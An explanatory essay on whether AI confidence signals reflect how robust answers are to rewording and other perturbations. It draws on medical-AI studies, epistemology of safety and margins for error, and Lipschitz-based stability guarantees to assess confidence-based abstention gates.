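# Whether an AI system's confidence tracks the robustness of its answers well enough to decide when it should abstain

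## Confidence signals, perturbations and abstention

A large language model is an AI system that produces text in response to a prompt. A confidence signal is a number between 0 and 1 that software can attach to one of the model's answers, and that people read as the chance that the answer is correct. Operators use these signals to decide which answers to act on. In medicine, for example, a program may accept high-scoring answers and send low-scoring ones to a clinician.

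In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) report a case in which abstaining only when confidence is low would have failed. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 an exam question about a patient with cirrhosis, and it correctly named hepatorenal syndrome, a kidney failure caused by liver disease. When they added a sentence stating that the patient identified as homosexual, the answer changed to HIV-associated nephropathy, a kidney disease that nothing in the case description supported, and the confidence score stayed high. They chose this case as an illustration. Across all their open-ended questions, the added sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 3.81 percentage points from 69.25%, and its average confidence by 2.29 points from 90.15%.

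An operator who saw only one of those two answers and its score would have had no sign that so small a change could overturn it. The issue is whether a high confidence signal shows that an answer would survive small changes in the question or the circumstances (philosophers call this a margin for error), and so whether an operator can use the signal to decide when the system should abstain.

A small change of this sort is a perturbation. It may affect the input, the context or the computation, and unless stated otherwise it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The simplest kind is rewording. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) give the example of asking whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax and then whether it shows a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. They tested nine models that take both images and text, and rewording changed between 3% and 37% of answers, depending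 on the model. Adding a sentence about the patient is less certain to leave the correct answer unchanged because identity can correlate with some conditions, as Testoni and Calixto concede. In the cirrhosis case, though, the clinical findings still pointed to the liver.

### Computing a confidence signal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cheapest confidence signals come straight from these probabilities. *EVADE* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system, uses the geometric mean over the n tokens of the answer:

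c = exp[(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the signal is its cube root, 0.71. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used a simpler signal for multiple-choice questions. They rescaled the probabilities of the five option letters to sum to one and took the largest. They caution that this measures relative preference among the options, not a calibrated chance of being right. One option can still score 0.9 when all five are poor.

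Another method shows the model its finished answer in a second prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The confidence signal is the normalized probability of the token "True". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten confidence signals across 11 models, calls this method P(True) and credits it to Kadavath and colleagues.

Verbalized confidence is simpler still, since it only requires prompting the model to state how sure it is, in words or as a number. It needs no access to token probabilities, which probably explains much of its appeal, but its record is mixed. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* found that self-reported confidence did not reliably correlate with accuracy on psychiatry questions. *EVADE* does not rely on it alone, and instead uses a weighted average of verbalized confidence and token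 probability.

Repetition worked better as a signal in the psychiatry study. A model that chose the same option on every trial was significantly more likely to have been right on its first attempt. To measure this self-consistency, researchers run one fixed prompt many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and take the share of runs that give the same answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, drew 30 samples per question, so 27 matching answers would give a self-consistency of 0.9. Some papers, including *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), describe such a score as a measure of answer stability. But because the prompt never changes, the score measures only stability under repeated sampling, which can differ greatly from stability under perturbation. Xu and colleagues took 995 questions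 that one model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, added misleading context, and saw accuracy fall from 100% to 33.8%. Deliberately misleading context is a harsh perturbation, so this result shows how much the two kinds of stability can differ but is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary rewording.

Semantic entropy also starts from repeated samples, but it groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Testoni and Calixto drew ten answers to each four-option question and computed the share pₖ that went to each option. The entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. They divided it by its largest possible value, log 4, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a confidence signal. If eight samples choose B and two choose D, the signal is 0.64. If the other two split between C and D instead, it drops to 0.54, while self-consistency is 0.8 in both cases. For free-text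 answers, Testoni and Calixto had another model group answers with the same clinical meaning. They also reshuffled the options before each draw, so their version already includes a mild perturbation.

Finally, an operator with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output) can train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that learns from answers known to be right or wrong to predict whether a new answer is right. Where the probe reads the activations matters a good deal. Xia and colleagues tested a probe called P(IK), which reads them at the end of the question, before any answer exists. It therefore gives the same score to every answer to that question, right or wrong. A probe called SAPLMA reads them at the end of the response, and its score does change when the answer changes.

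### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is well calibrated if its scores match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 70% of the answers scored at 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the score and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower values are better for both measures.

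Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

A confidence signal can be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and wrong answers, and it can discriminate well while being poorly calibrated. Suppose a system gives ten answers, seven correct and three wrong, each with a confidence of 0.7. Confidence matches accuracy exactly, so the ECE is 0, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because the scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If the correct answers instead score 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.6, the ECE rises to 0.25, which is poor,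 but the AUROC is 1, and abstaining below any threshold between the two scores removes every error. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, improves from 0.21 to 0.115.

Calibration and ranking also diverge in real signals. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Xia and colleagues found that a signal built from the model's attention heads had an ECE of only 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.61, while token probability had an ECE of 0.39 and an AUROC of 0.84. Token probability is clearly better for deciding which answers to withhold, since an operator can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, and a rescaling that preserves their order doesn't change the ranking.

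Even a good AUROC can mislead. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a signal based only on how hard each question was, ignoring the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 by separating easy questions from hard ones. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems use uncertainty, describes a related problem in real methods, which can be well calibrated overall and still struggle to tell right from wrong attempts at a single question. This matters for robustness because a signal that tracks only the difficulty of a question would not be expected to change when a rewording flips the answer.

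### Abstention, gates and selective risk

In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues define abstention as a model's refusal to answer, and allow for partial forms such as a hedged guess. For a system that also acts, abstention must include withholding an action by declining, asking a question or handing over to a person. Wen and colleagues list other reasons to abstain, such as an unanswerable question or a harmful request, but only low confidence is relevant here.

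A model may decide for itself when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) recorded GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions, then gave the model the option to abstain without specifying a confidence threshold. Confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as rival predictors such as question difficulty. A gate instead makes the decision by an explicit rule, letting an answer or action through only if a signal clears a threshold.

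Coverage is the share of cases a gate lets through, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Suppose ten answers have scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, and the ones at 0.93, 0.70 and 0.55 are wrong.

| Minimum score | Answers let through | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
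| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.94 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 makes the results worse, because the gate rejects two correct answers and still accepts the error with confidence 0.93. A stricter gate is safer only to the extent that the signal ranks correct answers above errors, and here the AUROC is a modest 0.62. The best row for an operator depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are.

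In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 861 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Keeping only the 80% of answers with the most decisive token probabilities cut the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%.

### Correctness, output stability and score stability

Selective risk measures errors on questions as originally worded, not how the system would respond to slightly different wordings. Two other properties describe that response. Output stability is the extent to which the answer stays the same across a stated set of perturbations. Score stability is the extent to which the confidence signal stays the same across them, whether or not the answer changes. Neither property implies the other or that the answer is correct.

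A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same when questions are reworded, even if many of its answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, with sampling randomness switched off. On one set of short factual questions, taking GPT-3.5's most common result across the wordings of each question lowered its accuracy by only 2.33 points. Yet its results were mixed on 39.83% of the questions, for instance correct for one wording and incorrect for another, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Rewording can also change answers without changing whether they are correct. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that it mostly moved models from one wrong answer to another.

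*PSF-Med* reports the reverse case, in which an answer is stable but does not deserve trust. When questions about whether a finding was present were reworded, MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 9.4% of them, about half the rate of the smaller MedGemma-4B. But it also gave the same answer on 85.0% of questions after Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, so some of its stability seems to have come from not using the X-ray. It was also less accurate than MedGemma-4B on the wider set of questions from the same hospital, at 76.7% against 88.3%.

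A model's confidence can vary between identical runs even when its answer doesn't. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a model called JEV chose the same option in three identical runs on 98.11% of questions, but its probability for that option was unchanged on only 45.09%. The average shift between runs was only about 0.015. A shift of that size would hardly matter for an answer at 0.99, but an answer at 0.905 could pass a threshold of 0.90 in one run and fail it in the next.

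The most worrying case for a gate is a score that stays steady while the answer changes. Alkaeed and colleagues reworded clinical questions for 16 small open models and found that the score moved by only 0.04 to 0.09 on average. Yet on 15% to 37% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Models whose answers changed more often did not reliably show larger shifts in score. Because this comparison uses whole-model averages, it leaves open whether the low-scoring answers within a single model are the ones that flip. The score is the probability of the model's top option, so a model that gives option A 0.8 under one wording and option B 0.8 under another has the same score both times, and a gate set at 0.75 would let both answers through.

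## What a margin for error requires

A correct answer can look partly like luck when it would be wrong in a very similar case. Philosophers have long asked how far from error a correct belief must be to count as knowledge. Their answers help specify what an operator would want a confidence signal to detect.

### Williamson's principle

In *Very Improbable Knowing*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2013) imagines someone looking from a distance at a plain dial with a single hand. The hand can point to many equally spaced, unmarked positions, and neighbouring positions are too close together for the viewer to tell apart. If the hand is at position w, then for all the viewer knows it could be at any position up to h steps away. Williamson describes h as the width of "the margin for error you require in order to know something". The viewer knows a claim about the hand only if the claim is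 true at all 2h + 1 positions from w − h to w + h, so the nearest position where it would be false must be more than h steps from w.

If the hand is at 4:00 and the required margin is 5 minutes, the viewer can know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. It is also true that the time is no later than 4:02, but the viewer doesn't know this, because they can't rule out 4:03.

The same arithmetic applies to an instrument. Suppose a gauge gives whole numbers, can be off by up to 2, and reads 20. The true value is then 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22. "At least 18" is true of all five values, so someone can know it from the reading. Someone who infers "at least 20" is right only by luck, even if the true value is 21, because the gauge could have given the same reading at 18 or 19.

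This gauge example measures the margin from the reading, while Williamson's dial measures it from the true position. In *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, Dutant defends measuring from the reading, arguing that a person can't rule out any value that could be true given the same estimate. Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* works through a stricter model in Williamson's style, in which you count 350 people in a lecture room with a margin of 5. If the count is exactly right, you know that there are between 345 and 355 people. If it is off by x, you know only that the number is within x + 5 of your count. On that model, a gauge that reads 20 when the true value is 19 supports only "between 17 and 23", so you don't know that the value is at least 18. An operator sees only the readings, and so could apply only Dutant's measure. But that measure needs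 a firm bound on the error, which gauges often have and language models don't.

Williamson also shows that a person can have the required margin with almost no evidence of having it. The viewer of the dial knows "between 3:55 and 4:05" only if the hand is at exactly 4:00, because at 4:01 the viewer's evidence would leave open times up to 4:06. If the dial has one position per minute and the hand is at 4:00, the evidence leaves 11 positions open, and the viewer knows the claim at only one of them. The claim therefore has probability 1 on the viewer's evidence, but the probability that the viewer knows it is 1/11. With more positions per minute, the probability of knowing approaches zero.

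It is easier to know that you know a looser claim. In Salow's lecture room example, someone knows that there are between 345 and 355 people, but the narrowest range they know that they know is 340 to 360. An abstention gate has to detect which answers have a margin for error, so by the same reasoning it should probably require a wider margin than the answers themselves need.

### Safety

Williamson's principle suits readings on a scale, but it is too strict for subjects with sharp boundaries. Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, points out that someone can know that 5 is prime even though its neighbour 6 is not. Safety is the condition that fits such cases. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely. Egré writes both conditions using Kp for "one knows p", Bp for "one believes p", and □ for "in every relevantly similar case".

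- Margin for error: Kp → □p
- Safety: Kp → □(Bp → p)

The margin-for-error principle requires p to be true in every similar case. Safety requires this only in similar cases where one still believes p, so it is strictly weaker than the margin-for-error principle. Berker stresses in *Luminosity Regained* that a nearby false belief is what blocks knowledge under the safety condition. A nearby case where p is false does not violate the condition if one would not believe p there.

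This matters for diagnosis, where the correct answer might have been different if one laboratory value had been different. Under the margin-for-error principle, nobody could then know the actual diagnosis, however good the doctor. Under safety, the doctor can know it, provided they would have noticed the different value and changed the diagnosis. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin-for-error principles don't even hold for all inexact knowledge. Critics have also offered counterexamples to safety, but Berker finds them unconvincing.

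Defenders of safety disagree about which errors count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the main versions. For Williamson, a false belief in any close case makes the original belief unsafe, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few in cases that are close but not very close. For an AI system, it matters more whether only the original belief counts. On a narrow version, which the encyclopedia attributes to Ernest Sosa, a belief is safe if it would be true in all close cases where the person holds it.

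In the cirrhosis case, an irrelevant sentence made GPT-5.1 switch from the correct answer, "hepatorenal syndrome", to a wrong one. On the narrow version of safety, the original answer was safe, because the model never gave it falsely. Williamson and Pritchard also offer wider versions, which count false beliefs in other propositions that the same method could easily have produced. On those versions, the switch makes the original answer unsafe. The wider versions are the useful ones here because operators worry about this kind of switch.

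### Vandenburgh on trust and robustness

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies safety to machine learning. His main example, taken from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A hospital trains it on negative images from one public dataset and positive images from another. The two sets differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. The model learns some of these differences and performs excellently in testing. Vandenburgh thinks the hospital still shouldn't rely on it, even if it also works reasonably well in practice.

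He argues that trusting an output means treating it as enough for belief, without further inquiry. On his view, believing something in this way is appropriate only if one is in a position to know it, and knowledge requires safety. He concludes that a model is trustworthy only if its outputs are robust enough for its users to know that they are correct. The argument concerns the users' beliefs, so it does not depend on whether a model can have beliefs.

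The premise that belief and action require knowledge is the most open to attack. Vandenburgh supports it with the example of a company that runs 80% of the buses in a city. If a bus causes a crash, a court can't hold the company liable on that figure alone, because the figure has no direct connection to who caused this crash. He adds that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even though its answers have little or no connection to who is ill. These cases show that a high share of correct answers can be a poor reason for trust, but not that action always requires knowledge. Doctors often start antibiotics before a laboratory has confirmed an infection, and they seem right to do so when delay is dangerous.

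Safety also requires a way to tell which cases are close. Vandenburgh rejects the average difference between pixel values as a measure of closeness for images. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, the situation would have been almost the same, but the measured distance could be large because the pixels would no longer line up. And if a hacker made a healthy patient's X-ray identical to a Covid patient's, the pixel distance would be zero even though the situation was very different. He leaves a formal measure of closeness to later work. Text has the same problem, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning by adding one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

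Vandenburgh similarly argues that the possibility of an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input on purpose to produce an error, counts against an output only where such an attack is likely. In one such attack, Su and colleagues (2019) changed an image classifier's answers by altering a single pixel. Someone could disguise mules as zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras. An operator can therefore make outputs safer by securing the inputs as well as by improving the model. By this standard, the misleading context that Xu and colleagues added to questions matters a great deal for a system that reads open web pages, and much less for one whose inputs the operator controls.

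### Two tests of an answer

To check whether an output is safe, Vandenburgh looks for a similar case in which the model would give the same output and be wrong. Suppose a model correctly identifies a gull in front of water. If it still answers "gull" when a warbler is put in front of the same water, its original answer was unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar with X-rays, combining healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients. The detector performed worse on these images.

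This check would miss the cirrhosis case, where the answer changed although the truth did not. A margin for error therefore requires testing both that the answer stays the same when irrelevant details change and that it changes when the truth does. Egré draws nearly the same distinction. He reserves "safety" for avoiding false belief in similar cases, and uses "robustness" for believing a proposition p in similar cases where p is true, which he writes as □(p → Bp).

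A stopped clock shows why a stable answer isn't enough. If a clock stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14, they form a true belief about the time. The clock would have shown the same time if they had moved it to another wall or dimmed the lights, but it would also have shown 8:14 at 8:15. An evaluator who changed only irrelevant details would give it a perfect score for output stability. MedGemma-27B behaved a little like this clock, keeping most of its answers when the X-ray was blank.

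The reverse failure is easy to find in language models. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but a longer phrasing of the same sentence with Hamburg. Such a model may never answer Berlin where that is wrong, but its answer still depends on the phrasing. Fierro and colleagues note that many studies count a model as knowing a fact if it completes one phrasing correctly, which misses this failure.

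An abstention gate can make a system safer but less robust. In Egré's example of knowledge that is safe without being robust, a person would suspend judgement in some similar case. Likewise, a system that answers one wording of a question and abstains on another avoids a false answer to the second but fails to give the true one. A system that always abstained would be perfectly safe but useless.

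A model can pass both tests without completely ignoring irrelevant features. Vandenburgh describes a toy model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, given x and an irrelevant y that is also 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, changing y moves z between 1 and 1.3, but the answer is right in every case. A confidence signal based on z would have imperfect score stability even though output stability was perfect.

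### Pritchard's parachute

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, reaches a harsher verdict than Vandenburgh. He accepts that generative AI may be highly reliable, in the statistical sense that a large share of its outputs are accurate, but argues that it is still an unsafe source, so trusting it is not a way to gain knowledge.

His main analogy is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every pull. Its opening is probable but fragile, and he thinks nobody should trust it despite the 99% figure. Similarly, he says you can't know that your lottery ticket has lost by thinking about the long odds, but you can by reading the result in a respected newspaper, because the newspaper could not easily have misprinted it.

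Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the parachute because it tends to make things up and can misdescribe images after pixel changes that people can't see. He attributes both problems to a lack of concern for truth, since the systems learn to imitate expert answers and are accurate only as a by-product. Users can still gain knowledge with such a system's help if they check its outputs independently.

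The evidence is too weak for the conclusion. Invented facts show that the error rate isn't zero, but they don't show that the correct answers were nearly wrong. For the image errors, Pritchard cites the same work by Su and colleagues that Vandenburgh does, and Vandenburgh's reply that changes to an image matter only where they are likely applies here too. The rewording studies are better evidence of fragility, since people often reword questions. But in Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, some models changed far more of their answers than others, which suggests that safety varies too much for a single verdict on generative AI. Deciding whether to abstain also requires a verdict on each answer.

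### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high share of true beliefs. Computational reliabilists such as Durán and Formanek, whom Vandenburgh opposes, apply this to algorithms and already insist that the share be measured under the conditions of use, not on a curated test set. They can agree that the Covid detector is untrustworthy, because its accuracy will fall in hospitals where the images look different. But they may say that once someone has measured that fall, safety adds nothing.

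Vandenburgh's own account of closeness strengthens this reply. He describes a second detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is rare and are unsafe where SARS is common. To explain this, he suggests that a possibility counts as close when its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. But the probability that a patient has SARS, given a Covid diagnosis, is a local error rate. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 positive results comes from a SARS patient at one hospital, and 200 in every 1,000 at another. The error rates of 0.1% and 20% are enough to show which hospital can rely on the detector.

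The parachute example is open to a similar reply. A 1% chance of death is far too high for a single jump, whatever its cause, and that may be the only reason we are reluctant to jump. Suppose a second design has 99 perfect parachutes out of 100 and one, which nobody can identify, that will never open. A jumper faces the same 1% risk with either design and has no reason to prefer one for today's jump. The lottery example doesn't separate safety from probability either. The long odds still apply to someone who has read the newspaper, so that person is even less likely to be wrong than someone who has only thought about the odds.

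But the two parachute designs differ when conditions change. In colder air, the one that nearly fails every time might fail on half of all jumps, while the other would still fail on 1%. The error rate from past jumps would not reveal this, but a test of how close each opening came to failure might. Operators of AI systems often face this problem, because users, wordings and software change faster than anyone can measure a new error rate.

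An average error rate can also hide differences between answers. If 1,000 answers contain 10 errors, all of them among 100 answers that change easily when someone rewords the question, the overall error rate is 1%, but it is 10% among the fragile answers and zero among the rest. Whether fragile answers actually contain more errors is an empirical question. A reliabilist can accept this and compute the two rates separately, but that means using fragility to classify the answers. Reliabilists also have to say which class of cases an answer belongs to before they can give it an error rate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that safety has the same difficulty, because it depends on what counts as using the same method.

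On balance, the reliabilist seems right about the ideal case. If an operator had an accurate error rate for this exact kind of answer in these exact conditions, also knowing whether the answer was safe would help little in deciding whether to act on it. But operators rarely have such a rate, and tests of safety can partly make up for this.

Margins for error can't replace error rates. Williamson (2009) argues in *Probability and Danger* that safety isn't probabilistic in structure. If each of 100 claims is true in every close case, then so is the claim that all 100 are true. But if the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. An operator who bears the losses from errors has to account for the 63% chance that at least one claim is false.

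### Probabilities that are high but easily overturned

Some philosophers have tried to account for robustness within a theory of probability. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability that evidence gives to a conclusion from the weight of that evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds weight either way.

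A rule due to Laplace illustrates the difference. If a system has been right s times in n trials and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it is right next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A system with 8 correct answers out of 8 gets 0.9, and so does one with 899 out of 998. If each then gets its next two answers wrong, the probability drops to 0.75 for the first system but only to 0.898 for the second.

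Brian Skyrms proposed a measure of this in the 1970s, called resiliency. It equals 1 minus the most that learning further facts could shift the probability, leaving out any facts that would settle the question outright. If the only further fact considered is that the next two answers are both wrong, the system with 8 trials has a resiliency of 0.85 and the one with 998 trials has 0.998. James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), explains why weight and resilience usually go together. Weightier evidence tends to concentrate belief on a narrow range of hypotheses about the underlying chance, which leaves less room for new data to move the probability.

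These measures concern new evidence, which a faithful rewording of a question doesn't provide. An ideal reasoner would assign the same probability whether asked about a collapsed lung or a pneumothorax. So a model whose answer flips when a question is reworded fails to meet a less demanding standard than the one Skyrms had in mind. Adding context to a prompt is closer to his case, because the context may be relevant.

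In *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), Hannes Leitgeb makes resilience a requirement for rational belief. On his theory, a rational person believes a proposition only if its probability is stably high, meaning that it stays above a threshold, such as one half, given any further information compatible with what the person believes. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, ticket 7 has a 0.99 probability of losing. But learning that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 12 would lower that probability to 0.5, so it isn't stably high. By contrast, if a patient has a certain disease with probability 0.99, and the only possibilities under consideration are that the patient has it or doesn't, then no information compatible with the disease and expressible in those terms can lower that probability.

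The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If one splits the disease into 99 equally likely variants, each with a probability of 0.01, the case has the same structure as the lottery. Learning that the patient has either variant 12 or no disease would then lower the probability of disease to 0.5. A high probability is stable only relative to a list of possibilities, much as an output is stable only relative to a chosen set of perturbations.

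## Why equal confidence can hide unequal margins

The relation between confidence and robustness is easiest to work out for an image classifier. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. Its confidence depends mainly on the gap m between the top two scores. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. For images, one common measure is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

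The input margin measures only how stable the output is, so a classifier that gave every input the same answer would have an infinite margin, whether or not that answer was correct.

### The gap and the sensitivity

If the top class leads by m, and its lead over any other class changes by at most L per unit of distance, then moving the input a distance d can reduce the lead by at most Ld. The answer therefore can't change within a distance of m/L. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) defines it for the gap between each pair of classes.

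With two classes, the usual formula for turning scores into confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982. If the gap can change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, the answer is guaranteed to hold within a distance of 4/L. That distance is 2 when L is 2, but only 0.1 when L is 40. A system that abstains when confidence is below 0.95 would give both answers.

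The guaranteed distance is a minimum, so the real input margin may be larger, but it follows a similar relation. If the nearest input with a different answer is at distance d, the gap falls from m to zero over that distance at an average rate of s = m/d, so d = m/s. An answer with a gap of 4 and a rate of 8 has a confidence of 0.982 and an input margin of 0.5, while one with a gap of 2 and a rate of 1 has a lower confidence, 0.881, but a larger margin, 2. Confidence ranks margins reliably only where this rate is similar across inputs.

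Recalibration can't fix this. If an operator triples every score, a gap of 4 becomes 12 and confidence rises from 0.982 to 0.99999, but the sensitivity also triples and the answer to every input stays the same.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on a single small photograph. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to close it. The other network was built so that its whole list of scores changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. When that limit is L and the gap is m, the answer is guaranteed to hold within a distance of m/(√2·L), a result that goes back at least to *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The constrained network's answer was guaranteed to hold within about 0.24, which implies a gap of only 0.34. In two-class terms, the ordinary network's confidence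 would be 0.99996 and the constrained network's 0.58, yet the constrained network's margin was more than three times as large.

Such guarantees have two limitations. First, an operator needs to know L. The simple way to estimate it is to multiply the sensitivities of all the layers, but for an ordinary network the result is usually far too pessimistic to be useful. Second, as Brau and colleagues stress, the guarantee covers stability, not correctness, so a confidently wrong answer is guaranteed to stay wrong for nearby inputs. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) partly addresses the second problem by starting from examples with known labels. Its system answers a new case only if every scoring function that fits those examples and respects the sensitivity limits would choose the same class, and otherwise abstains.

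### Margin consistency

A gate compares answers from one network, so its reliability depends on how much sensitivity varies among that network's inputs. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by gap gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be, for every required distance, a threshold on the gap that separates the answers that hold within that distance from those that don't.

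A limit on sensitivity isn't enough to make a network margin-consistent. If the limit L is 2, an input with a margin of 1 may have a gap of 1.9 while an input with a margin of 3 has a gap of 0.5. Both are within the limit, but the input with the smaller margin has the larger gap. When the limit is known, a large gap shows that an answer is stable, but an answer with a small gap may be stable too.

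Ngnawé and colleagues tested how often the condition roughly holds in 32 image classifiers. All had been through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Without such training, almost every image has a tiny margin, so there is little to rank. They used an attack program to search for the smallest alteration that changed each answer, and compared its size with the gap. In 30 of the classifiers, Kendall's rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the measures put roughly 84% to 93% of image pairs in the same order. The other two classifiers had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43.

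Suppose an operator wants to catch 95% of the answers that someone could change by altering each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. A threshold on the gap that does this would also reject between 12% and 33% of the robust answers from the 30 consistent classifiers, and about 83% of those from the other two. High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, since one of those two was the most accurate of all 32, at 93.7%. Both were trained with methods that try to enlarge input margins directly, which may partly explain their high rejection rates.

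For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate the input margin from the classifier's internal activations. The correlations rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the activations contained information about fragility that the gap did not.

These tests looked for the worst possible alteration. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, instead used mild, ordinary ones: a slight rotation, blur, noise, JPEG compression, and small changes in brightness and contrast. The Spearman rank correlation between an image's gap and the share of these changes that left its answer the same averaged 0.55. (Spearman's measure isn't directly comparable with Kendall's.) Larger gaps therefore tended to go with more stable answers, but only loosely. How far a change moved an image was also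 a poor guide to how often it flipped the answer. On one set of photographs, brightening moved the images about twice as far as JPEG compression did, but it flipped only 2.8% of answers, while compression flipped 21.7%.

Confidence did much worse on images that Kalita and Singh had altered to cause errors. In a random pair of one altered and one untouched image, the altered image had the higher confidence about 63% of the time. This kind of attack can move an image's score far past the decision boundary while barely changing its pixels, which produces a very confident answer with a very small input margin.

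Kalita and Singh also obtained a guarantee without knowing L. An answer can flip only if its gap is at most √2 times the distance its list of scores moves. For each image in a separate set, they measured the largest movement and multiplied it by √2, then used these values to set a threshold on the gap. With 1,000 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. The method needs no correct labels, and the failure rate stayed within its limit in all 84 runs.

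The 5% is a share of all cases, though, not of those that clear the threshold. If only 20% of answers clear it, as many as a quarter of those could still flip. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the earlier ones. Kalita and Singh tested it only on images, but the proof doesn't require images. An operator could in principle apply it to a language model's option scores, with a stated set of rewordings as the changes. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves a similar result for models that choose among fixed answers: the top answer keeps its place if every score moves by less than half the gap.

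### Proving that confident answers are stable

Tests on a sample of inputs can't rule out fragile, confident answers on other inputs. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a network has none. They call a network robust at threshold κ and tolerance ε if, whenever its confidence in an answer is above κ, it gives the same answer to every input within ε. Without the confidence condition, only a network that always gave the same answer could pass, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together.

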